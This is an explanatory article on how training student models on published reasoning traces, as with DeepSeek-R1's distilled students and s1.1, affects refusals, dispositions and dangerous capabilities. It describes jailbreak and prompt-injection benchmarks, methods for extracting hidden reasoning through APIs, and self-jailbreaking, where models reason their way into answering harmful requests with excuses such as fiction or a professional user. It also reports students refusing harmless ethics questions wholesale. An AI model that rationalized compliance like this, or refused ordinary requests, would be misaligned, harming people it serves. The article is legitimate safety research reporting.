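# How training on published reasoning traces affects model safety and spreads dangerous capabilities

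## How reasoning traces become training data for other models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how probable each next token is. On a competition problem, a trace can run to thousands of tokens of trial, checking and backtracking. Because a trace is ordinary text, anyone who obtains it can train another model on it.

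Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the technique as a cheap way to move skills from a large model into a smaller one. A company that distills its own model can also use the teacher's internal activations or its full list of probabilities for each token, but outsiders usually have only the text. The student almost always starts from an existing model, its parent, which already has its own tendencies, including which requests it refuses.

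### What training on a trace rewards

The usual way to train on traces is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given examples token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer. With $\theta$ for the student's parameters, the loss on one example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

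The student model assigns a probability to each token in the teacher's output, given the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss. The prompt's tokens don't count toward this total. For example, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computed the loss on the traces and solutions but not on the questions.

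So the loss rewards a student model for imitating a solution even when the solution is wrong. The *s1* data, for example, contain many wrong solutions. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in the first version of the dataset and 63.0% in the second. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and the student models still improved.

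If every prompt in the dataset is a mathematics problem, no term in the loss depends on how the student replies to a request for help with a poisoning. The loss also has no term that keeps the student close to its parent. Training can therefore change the parameters that carry the parent's refusals if doing so makes the teacher's reasoning traces more probable. The formula alone doesn't show whether those parameters will change, or in which direction, so the question needs experiments.

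In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model writes its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes sampling 16 attempts per question, comparing each attempt's score with the group average, and pushing the model toward the attempts that scored above it. Unlike plain SFT, the training objective also includes a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. An RL scorer can judge any behavior the developer cares about, including refusals, whereas SFT can teach only what its examples contain.

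### Where the traces come from

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, are the easiest source of reasoning traces. They output the full trace, and a developer with enough hardware can generate as many as needed. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model under a permissive license in January 2025. Others then ran it over large problem sets and posted the results, so developers can train on R1's traces without querying the model themselves. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025), for example, includes a dataset of mathematics traces distilled from R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them.

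Commercial APIs, which let programs call a company's models for a fee, used to reveal more of a model's reasoning than they do now. Muennighoff and colleagues built their first dataset by sending 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API, which returned a trace with each answer. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic now tells developers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought". The customer also receives the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that later turns of a conversation can use it. Claude Mythos Preview omits even the summary unless the developer asks for it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning tokens as internal, and Vercel, which resells access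 to many models, lists a reasoning summary as an option when calling them.

Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning does not fully prevent others from collecting that reasoning as training data. The Frontier Model Forum lists ways to extract hidden reasoning, such as asking the model to show step-by-step working in its answer or giving it a candidate chain of thought to critique. Companies have also reported large campaigns to extract reasoning through their APIs.

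Some distillation is unintentional. Guo and colleagues trained R1's base model on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. A base model that researchers consider clean may therefore have learned from another company's model before an experiment begins.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

Much of the safety literature builds on R1, and the order of its training stages matters. Guo and colleagues began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then ran a first round of RL that rewarded correct answers, proper format and consistent language. Next, they had the resulting checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training) attempt a large set of problems, and kept only the correct attempts, about 600,000 of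 them. They added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, many reused from the training data of an earlier chat model, and fine-tuned on the whole set. Only after this did they run a second round of RL, which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct reasoning. The safety reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness and safety rewards were used only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps.

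The students were trained on the same set of 804,745 samples. About three quarters were mathematics (395,285) or code (211,129). Another 20,519 covered science and logic, and the remaining 177,812 covered general tasks (writing, factual questions, translation and role-play). The report's description of the set includes no category of harmful requests, though the reused chat data may have contained some.

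The R1 report loosely describes the samples as R1's own, but according to its appendix, the reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after the first round of RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the same order. The model that wrote the traces had not yet been through the harmlessness training. Safety scores for the released R1 therefore measure a later model, whose behavior the students may not copy.

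| Student | Parent checkpoint | Type of parent |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruction-tuned |

Qwen is a model family from Alibaba, and Llama is Meta's. A base model has learned to do little more than continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to act as an assistant, which normally includes refusing harmful requests. Only the 70B student started from an instruction-tuned model, so only it had an assistant's refusals to lose. The other five did not start from the instruction-tuned model of the same size (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example), so a difference between the two does not show that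 the traces removed anything.
The proper comparison is with a matched baseline, a model that has the same starting point as the student but did not train on the traces. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled R1 model is less safe than its safety-aligned base, and the interpretation of that result depends first on which student was tested.

Guo and colleagues trained the students with SFT alone, making two to three passes over the data. They skipped RL to show what distillation could do by itself. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, the 32B student solved 72.6% of problems. A 32B Qwen model that the same team trained directly with RL, without a teacher, solved 47.0%. For a developer with a small model and a limited budget, copying a strong teacher was clearly the better choice.

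### s1.1 and the thousand-trace student

The s1.1 models show how little data the method needs. Muennighoff and colleagues cut their 59,029 questions down to 1,000, favoring ones that were hard, varied and well formatted. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Gemini's traces for these questions, which took 315 parameter updates and 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. A week after releasing that model, they regenerated the traces with R1 and used them to train s1.1 from the same parent, with the same procedure. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% for the parent to 56.7% for s1.1. The contest has only 30 problems, but a gain of nine is hard to attribute to chance. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists versions of s1.1 based on Qwen models of several sizes.

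Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that a thousand examples are enough because the parent model's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, which fine-tuning merely activates. If they are right, a small dataset can produce a large change in behavior, and there is no reason to assume that only the behavior the developer wanted will change. For safety research, s1.1 is in one respect a cleaner case than most of the R1 students, because its parent was an assistant already trained to refuse some requests.

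### Four things called safety

Writers on distillation use "safety" in at least four senses, and whether a student model inherits it from its teacher depends on the sense.

Training on text can in principle change a model's refusals, dispositions and dangerous capabilities, because all three reside in its parameters. Refusal is the most familiar. Safety training adjusts the parameters so that the model declines certain requests, and most benchmarks test this. A disposition is a broader tendency, such as flattering, deceiving, or cheating on a task when nobody is checking, and it can appear in conversations with no harmful request. Dangerous capability is the knowledge and skill that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. It doesn't depend on how often the model refuses, and better reasoning can increase it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1's reasoning makes the harmful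 plans it can give under attack more workable.

External safeguards are protections outside a model's parameters, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring. DeepSeek's own service, for example, compares the user's message with a list of keywords after each exchange. If something matches, the service sends the conversation and written safety standards to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and uses its verdict to decide whether to retract the answer. On DeepSeek's 1,120 in-house safety questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without this system and 8.5% with it. When jailbreak instructions (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) were added to the questions, the rates were 85.9% without the system and 4.3% with it.

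SFT cannot transfer the keyword list or the reviewing model to a student, because it only changes the student's parameters to better predict the teacher's tokens, and both filters are separate software on the provider's servers. They affect the training data only by removing an answer or replacing it with a stock refusal. A student might learn to imitate the stock refusal, but that behavior would then depend on its parameters, and further training can weaken it. Even a student that copied R1 perfectly would give unsafe answers to 25.2% of those questions. So would R1 itself on a private machine, as Guo and colleagues point out when they urge developers to add a similar system.

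Filters also make it harder to compare the safety of student models with that of commercial teachers. In DeepSeek's tests, the scores for other companies' models reflect both the models themselves and any filters the companies run. A student may therefore look much less safe than a commercial teacher only because it lacks the teacher's filters.

### Attack success rate and the three outcomes

The standard measure of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, so a lower ASR is safer. The "attack" is often just a blunt request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested each model on 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used a second model to rate each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). The threshold for a successful attack was 2. The parent models' ASR was below 5%, and it rose to between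 60% and 95% after reasoning training.

An ASR depends on which parts of the output are rated and which requests are used. Yong and Bach rated only the final answer, but including the trace can change the result a great deal. Without its external filter, R1 scored 58.0% for safety on the benchmark HarmBench when its trace was hidden and 35.0% when the trace was included. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's weak HarmBench result largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which few people have in mind when they worry about dangerous AI. Because of these differences, figures from two papers are rarely comparable, though figures from the same test before and after training usually are. ASR also measures only refusal, so a student can pick up a bad disposition or a new capability without any change in its ASR.

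By that measure, training a student on a teacher's text can have three relevant outcomes. Safety transfers when the student moves toward a safe teacher. It degrades when the student ends up less safe than it began. It inverts when data chosen to be safe makes the student less safe. The figures below are invented to illustrate these outcomes.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Teacher's ASR | Parent's ASR | Training text | Student's ASR |
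|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 5% | 40% | teacher's traces on mixed requests | 15% |
| Degrades | 10% | 5% | teacher's traces on mathematics | 45% |
| Inverts | 5% | 20% | teacher's traces refusing harmful requests | 35% |

The student that degrades has a far higher attack success rate (ASR) than either its parent or its teacher, so it cannot simply have copied the teacher's rate. If the teacher's ASR had been 60%, the same result would be ambiguous, because either imitation of the teacher or damage to the parent's refusals could explain it.

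Inversion is the easiest of the three to misdiagnose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer takes a parent with an ASR of 5%, trains it on mathematics traces mixed with some refusals, and gets a student at 20%. The refusals may still have helped. If the mathematics traces alone would have produced 45%, the refusals prevented more than half of the increase. The developer can tell whether the refusals raised or lowered the ASR only by repeating the training without them. A claim of transfer needs a similar check, because a fall from 40% to 15% is weak evidence that the teacher's safety transferred if traces from a much less safe teacher would have produced the same fall.

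## Safety scores before and after training on traces

Only the 70B model among R1's six students was already an assistant before training on R1's traces, so it offers the cleanest before-and-after test. Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran that test in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, giving the same prompts to the student and its parent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For comparison, they also tested R1, DeepSeek-V3 (a non-reasoning chat model) and OpenAI's o3-mini.

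The largest test, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 prompts covering the risk categories in government regulations and company policies. Three more tests, from the cybersecurity suite CyberSecEval, include requests for help with known attack techniques, attempts to make the model run malicious code, and conversations in which the model is told to trick a simulated victim (spear phishing). The team also tried jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in the input to override the model's task). GPT-4o judged the answers.

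| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 (parent) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) | V3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, % safe | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 38.8 | 70.1 |
| Attack techniques, % safe | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 14.6 | 80.9 |
| Code interpreter, % safe | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Spear phishing, % safe | 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Jailbreaks, ASR % (lower is safer) | 810 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 84.6 | 56.6 |
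| Prompt injection, ASR % (lower is safer) | 251 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 15.5 |

The student's safety fell most on the code-interpreter test, where its share of safe answers was 27 percentage points below its parent's. The AIR-Bench gap is only 7 points, but on 5,694 prompts that is far more than chance would produce. The gap on attack techniques is 18 prompts out of 377, about one and a half standard errors, and could be noise. On phishing, the parent gave almost no safe answers, so the student's score had little room to fall.

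Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation lowered safety in all their safety tests, but in their jailbreak test the student's attack success rate was almost 8 points lower than its parent's. The student also complied fully with 94.8% of 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, against 96.8% for the parent, so it had not simply become more willing to answer anything.

The teacher's scores help a little to distinguish imitation from damage. On jailbreaks and prompt injection, the student scored within about a point of R1, as imitation would predict. On AIR-Bench, it scored below both its parent and R1, so it can't simply have copied R1's rate. This reading is uncertain, though, because the checkpoint that wrote the training traces had not yet had R1's harmlessness training, and nobody in this audit tested it.

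### How harmful an unsafe answer is, and where the harm sits

A safe-or-unsafe verdict counts a vague paragraph and a working plan as the same failure. To measure the difference, Zhou and colleagues took the AIR-Bench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and scored the answers for helpfulness with two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a response. The reasoning models' unsafe answers scored higher. In the phishing conversations, the average score for persuasion, rapport and argumentation, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 1.96 for its student, compared with 2.17 for V3 and 2.89 for R1. The smaller difference deserves some caution because Llama 3.3, the student's parent model, did the grading. If the result holds, ASR understates the change, because the student's unsafe answers are more useful to an attacker as well as more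 frequent on some tests.

The team also scored the traces separately from the answers. For the 70B student, 46.0% of answers on AIR-Bench were safe but only 40.4% of traces. On the code-interpreter test, 43.2% of answers and 35.0% of traces were safe, and R1 showed the same gap. Llama 3.3 writes no traces, so there is no trace score from before training. In the worse cases, the model works through the harmful request in its trace, notes that the request is illegal, and then refuses in its answer. One trace discussed phishing and compromised suppliers as ways into the United Nations' network before the model declined to help. In milder cases, the model notices the risk early and steers toward something legitimate, but mentions some related information on the way. Anyone who trains on such outputs and filters them by the final answer would therefore keep traces that contain harmful material.

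### The R1 students in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students for the telecom company China Unicom, then retrained the series on safety data. Its benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and open questions that a model should decline to answer. The published percentages correspond to 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 463 open ones. The "before" columns give the scores of the instruction-tuned model that the team paired with each student.

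| Student | Multiple-choice accuracy before | After | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Accuracy fell for four students and rose for two, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an overall decline. They suggest the Llama 8B model gained because DeepSeek's training data included Chinese instructions that made up for a lack of Chinese in the model's original training. Every student did worse on discrimination, by as much as 25 points for the 7B model.

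But five of the six "before" models are not the ones the students were trained from. Zhang and colleagues write that they are, while *DeepSeek-R1* lists an instruction-tuned starting model only for the 70B student. The 10-point gap at 14B is therefore a difference between two models that Alibaba and DeepSeek trained separately from the same base model.

The 70B pair is the only true before-and-after comparison in this study. The student got worse at labeling risky content: it answered 76 fewer multiple-choice questions correctly than its parent, and discrimination questions account for 66 of that difference. On the open questions, it was if anything better at not producing such content, with a slightly higher refusal rate (55.1% against 52.5%) and 16 harmful answers, compared with the parent's 32.

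Comparing a student with a model that isn't its parent is still useful to a developer who wants to know, for example, whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or the 14B student is safer. Testing the real parent is difficult because a base model often continues a prompt instead of answering it, and an ASR measured on such text means little. Comparing students of different sizes doesn't help, because DeepSeek also varied the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), which was five times as high for the 1.5B student as for the 70B student.

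### Six dimensions and three training routes

The same problem affects an audit that covers much more than refusal. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ten reasoning models with five instruction-tuned baselines, all between 1.5B and 14B parameters. They scored only the final answers, on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgment, privacy and the handling of questions about recent news.

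The audit sorts the reasoning models into three training routes: "SFT" on reasoning traces, RL, and "distillation". The SFT group consists of three s1.1 models, and the distillation group consists of four R1 students. Both groups learned to imitate text from R1 with the same kind of loss, so both are SFT and distillation by the usual definitions. The groups differ in the amount of data (a thousand traces in the s1.1 recipe, about 800,000 samples for the R1 students) and in the starting model, which is an assistant in the s1.1 recipe and a base model for all four R1 students in this audit.

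The table gives the published averages for each route. The last column shows the average for only the four baselines that have an R1 student of the same size and family, calculated from the audit's model-by-model figures.

| Measure (%) | Five baselines | SFT (s1.1) | RL | Distillation (R1 students) | Four baselines paired with R1 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 41.93 | 31.37 | 20.28 | 20.01 |
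| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 4.46 | 14.40 | 10.50 | 4.50 |
| Accuracy on short ethics questions | 59.14 | 25.72 | 53.31 | 52.49 | 53.38 |
| Refusal of those ethics questions | 0.52 | 82.73 | 15.77 | 32.00 | 0.65 |
| Refusal of questions about news after training | 24.52 | 77.39 | 16.66 | 8.15 | 26.74 |

Toxicity is the average score that Perspective API, an automatic rater, gave to continuations of 1,200 offensive prompts. Average toxicity barely rose under distillation when the four R1 students are compared with their own baselines. The raw averages rose from 17.72% to 20.28% mostly because the five-model baseline average includes Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has a very low score and no R1 student. Individual models changed much more than the average. The 1.5B and Llama 8B students each scored more than 11 points higher than their baselines, while the 7B student scored 17 points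 lower and the 14B student 5 points lower. Using the matched baselines also reduces the fall in ethics accuracy from nearly 7 points to about 1, but it does not reduce the jump in refusals of harmless ethics questions, which all four students show.

Most of the rise in stereotyping comes from one small model, the 1.5B student. When asked whether it agreed with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", it gave stereotyped replies 39% of the time, against 16% for its baseline. The other three students scored between 0% and 2%, close to their baselines. The RL average also comes almost entirely from one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which scored 43%, while the other two RL models in that test scored almost zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists R1's 1.5B student as DeepScaleR's starting point. Most of what Kini and colleagues attribute to RL at this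 size was therefore already present before the RL began. The two models' toxicity scores are also similar, at 23.3% for the student and 23.6% for DeepScaleR.

Privacy improved most clearly. The prompts contained invented or leaked personal details, and the test measured whether the model would repeat them. After three examples in which the assistant disclosed such details, the baselines leaked them 96.53% of the time and the R1 students 49.70%. After three examples of refusing, the figures were 22.36% and 5.12%. With the disclosing examples, each of the four students leaked less than its baseline, but caution does not explain all of this improvement. The 1.5B student leaked in 40% of those cases and refused in only 7%. In more than half it did neither, perhaps because it failed to produce the requested detail.

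### The fall from 80% to 20%

Kini and colleagues open with a chart in which scores for safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and news questions all get worse, while mathematics improves. No single model in the audit shows all of these changes. The safety bar comes from the R1 students, the stereotyping bar from the RL models, and the toxicity, ethics, privacy and news bars from the s1.1 models. The chart shows privacy falling from 77.6% to 17.3% because it uses the s1.1 models, but the R1 students improved on the same test.

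The safety score fell from 80% for the instruction-tuned models to 20% for the distilled ones. The score is 100% minus the ASR on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts about violence, fraud, self-harm and similar subjects. This drop is the most striking result in the chart but also the hardest to check, because Kini and colleagues give model-by-model results for the other five dimensions but not for this one. Readers therefore can't tell whether one weak student accounts for most of it, as happened with stereotyping. Also, none of the four R1 students had an instruction-tuned parent. The 60-point gap should concern anyone who plans to deploy these students in place of the instruction-tuned models, but it doesn't clearly measure how much safety was lost through training on traces.

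The s1.1 results deserve more weight because each model seems to be compared with the one it was trained from. The original 32B model started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and this assumes the smaller versions follow the same recipe. After training, toxicity rose at all three sizes, from an average of 24.0% to 41.9%, and stayed about as high when the instructions forbade toxic text. In the test with the three examples of refusing to share personal details, leaks rose from 31.6% to 82.7%.

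Training on a thousand long traces seems to have disrupted the 1.5B model generally, beyond making it less safe. The model refused every one of the short ethics questions and got worse at the task it was trained for. Its accuracy fell from 49.8% to 42.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 6.7% to zero on the 2024 AIME. The chart shows a rise in mathematics because it averages this model's scores with those of two much stronger models.

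### Measuring the distance from the baseline

Kini and colleagues propose a single quantity, drift, to connect these results. Their hypothesis is that training on reasoning shifts the model's whole distribution of responses, and that the models that shift furthest lose the most. They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, let $P$ be the reasoning model's distribution over responses and $Q$ the baseline's. Summed over every possible response $y$, the divergence is

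$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log\big(P(y \mid x)\,/\,Q(y \mid x)\big)$$

In practice, they sample responses from the reasoning model, compute the probability of each response under that model and under the baseline, and average the natural logarithm of the ratio. The average is zero if the models are identical. A value of 10 means a typical response is about 22,000 times more probable under the reasoning model than the baseline. They did this only for the 1.5B models.

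| Pair of 1.5B models | News questions | Ethics questions | Toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct against its base model | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) against Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
| s1.1 (SFT) against Qwen2.5-Instruct | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |
| R1 student (distillation) against Qwen2.5-Instruct | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |

The s1.1 model has by far the largest values and the worst scores on toxicity and ethics, as the hypothesis predicts. The pattern is weaker on news questions. The R1 student is no further from the baseline than an ordinary instruction-tuned model is from its base model, yet its refusal rate on questions whose answers it could not have known fell from 29% to 13%.

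Length complicates the comparison. The logarithm adds up over tokens, so a small difference of 0.3 per token over a 1,000-token trace comes to 300, as much as a huge difference of 3 per token over 100 tokens. Kini and colleagues point to the cause by splitting a response into its trace $z$ and its answer $y$. Written out, the rule for splitting the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,Q(z,y \mid x)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,Q(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,Q(y \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

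The first term covers the trace, and the second covers the answer that follows. If both models would give the same answer after the same trace, the second term is zero, but the total can still be very large because the baseline would rarely write such a trace. A high value may therefore mean only that the model now writes out its reasoning, which was the purpose of the training.

The R1 student descends from a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rather than from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so "drift" is also a misleading term for the difference between the student and the Instruct model. For that pair, and for DeepScaleR, KL divergence measures the distance between two related models. Kini and colleagues call the analysis diagnostic rather than causal. KL divergence could still serve as a quick warning that a model needs retesting, but it can't replace the tests.

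### Newer audits and newer students

A second audit, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), ran 46 tests on 121 models and also found that R1 students refuse less than ordinary assistants. The Llama-3.1-8B assistant scored 96.6 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, and the R1 student of the same size scored 73.4. The student also scored lower on resistance to jailbreaks, at 43.9 against 55.4, while the two models were about equally willing to answer harmless prompts. The student was trained from the base model rather than from the assistant, so these gaps compare two finished models and don't measure safety lost in training.

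That audit's headline result is a "robustness collapse" from 56.9 to 2.6 for the same student. The test measures accuracy on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, after small changes to the wording, not refusal of harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to overconfident, brittle predictions, which they say arise because R1 students imitate fixed teacher text and never get corrections on their own text. A simpler possible explanation is that the test cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, so a model still writing its trace at that point would have given no answer. Neither explanation easily accounts for R1-Qwen3-8B, a later student that scored 65.6 on the same test. It also scored 88.8 for refusing harmful requests, better than the older student, but the published leaderboard has no Qwen3-8B baseline for comparison.

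Both 2026 audits test trace-trained students from 2025, including R1-Qwen3-8B, so they don't show whether students released in 2026 have the same gaps. Developers have had time to add safety training after distillation, and a student that received it could score quite differently.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides the closest newer evidence. It reports on three student models trained for the study on harmless instructions and responses, not reasoning traces. Each student was tested against its own starting model, so differences between starting models don't distort the comparison. All three had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than their starting models on most benchmarks. Safety can therefore drop without training on traces, although traces may make the drop larger.

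### What a lower score leaves unexplained

Comparing a student with its true parent can show whether safety fell, by how much, and on which tests. For students trained on R1's text, this evidence comes from the s1.1 models and the 70B student, which lost safety on some tests and gained it on others. Yong and Bach's results also count where they compared a student with its true parent, and their increases in ASR are much larger. None of these comparisons identifies the cause. The student may have imitated an unsafe teacher, or the training may have weakened its refusals regardless of the teacher. The model may also produce reasoning in its trace that justifies complying with a harmful request, as in the self-jailbreaking study.

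The template study shows that a student's safety score can depend heavily on the chat template, a detail unrelated to the teacher. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. When the researchers distilled a student from Google's Gemma family with the standard chat template, its ASR on the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench rose by 35.32 points. When they trained without that template and tested with it, the rise was 3.14 points. Auditors who tested only the first student would probably have attributed the rise to the data.

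A lower refusal rate also does not show that the student has stopped recognizing harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate requests a model should refuse from those it should answer, based on the model's internal activations. In four pairs of models, probes trained on a base model worked about as well on its R1 student, even though the internal geometry can change a great deal. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, Deniz and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.09 between the Llama 8B student's activations and those of the model they compared it with. Training on traces may therefore reduce refusals without removing the information needed to refuse. But the probe study did not test behavior, and on one of its datasets a classifier given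 only the words of the request did nearly as well as the probes. To find out which part of the training changes the refusals, researchers have to train several students from one parent and change one part of the training at a time.

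## Why training on harmless problems weakens refusals

When the training data are all mathematics or code, the SFT loss doesn't penalize a model for refusing less often, but that alone doesn't explain why models so often become more compliant. Researchers have offered three explanations.

The oldest explanation is forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites the parameters responsible for refusals and nothing in the data restores them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical version in which early updates on an unrelated task may barely affect the parameter directions that safety depends on, but later updates drift into them.

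Another explanation is that the student becomes more compliant in general. Every example in a mathematics dataset shows a request followed by an earnest attempt to fulfil it, and the student may learn to respond to all requests this way.

Training on harmless problems also teaches a student model to keep reasoning until it reaches an answer. The model may then treat the wrongness of a request as another obstacle to work around.

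A model that has forgotten how to refuse and one that has learned a habit of complying are hard to tell apart by their behavior. If the cause is habit rather than forgetting, though, the model should be safer when it writes no reasoning trace.

### The self-jailbreaking study

Yong and Bach make the fullest case for the habit. They studied self-jailbreaking, in which a model recognizes that a request is harmful but reasons its way into fulfilling it in its trace, although the user has offered no excuse or trick. They tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. These included three s1.1 models, two R1 students and two models they class as trained only with RL. Each model answered the 313 StrongREJECT prompts with its thinking fixed at 500 tokens.

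GPT-5 scored the answers and separately marked the self-jailbreaking sentences in the traces. To check the marking, Yong and Bach annotated 250 traces by hand, nearly 8,300 sentences in all. When GPT-5 reported self-jailbreaking in a trace, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the traces that contained any.

After reasoning training, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from below 5% to between 60% and 95%, and self-jailbreaking appeared in 20–60% of the successful attacks. At least 40% of the successes in every model therefore need another explanation, as Yong and Bach acknowledge. The ASR threshold is also low, since it counts an answer that is mostly unhelpful but contains one useful detail. The two R1 students started from base models, so they had no assistant's refusals to lose. The s1.1 models provide firmer evidence, with an ASR of 80.2% for the 7B version. A Llama 3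 8B model that Yong and Bach trained on the s1 data reached 81.7%.

The excuses follow a few patterns: the user might be a security professional, the question might be for a story, answering might do some good, or the act might be legal somewhere. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for common markers of these excuses, such as "maybe the user", "fiction" and "hypothetical", and found none. The students therefore did not copy the excuses from R1's traces.

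In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly describes the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models directly whether the prompts were safe, the models labeled 95–99% of them unsafe. The first figure is high partly because the instructions to GPT-5 define self-jailbreaking as rationalizing by a model that clearly understands the harm. The second comes from a test that used only harmful prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

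### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

Yong and Bach examined the model's activations to see what changes inside it. For each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the residual stream. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a tendency such as compliance often corresponds to a direction in that space.

They looked for the directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the parent of s1.1-7B, because it follows instructions more reliably than the student. They gave it 100 questions from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions) told the model either to help with everything or to decline everything. Yong and Bach kept the responses that obeyed, and averaged the activations over the response tokens. The compliance direction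 at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{comply}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{refuse}}$$

They found the "perceived harmfulness" direction in the same way, except that they had the model classify each question as safe or unsafe and used system prompts to dictate the verdict. This direction separates "unsafe" verdicts from "safe" ones, which may differ from whatever the model uses when nobody asks for a verdict.

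Projection measures how far an activation points along a direction. With $h_\ell$ for the activation at the last token of a sentence, and $V$ for the direction vectors of all layers strung together, the score is

$$s_\ell = \frac{\langle h_\ell, v_\ell\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

A rise in the compliance score means that the activations have become more like those of the parent when it was helping.

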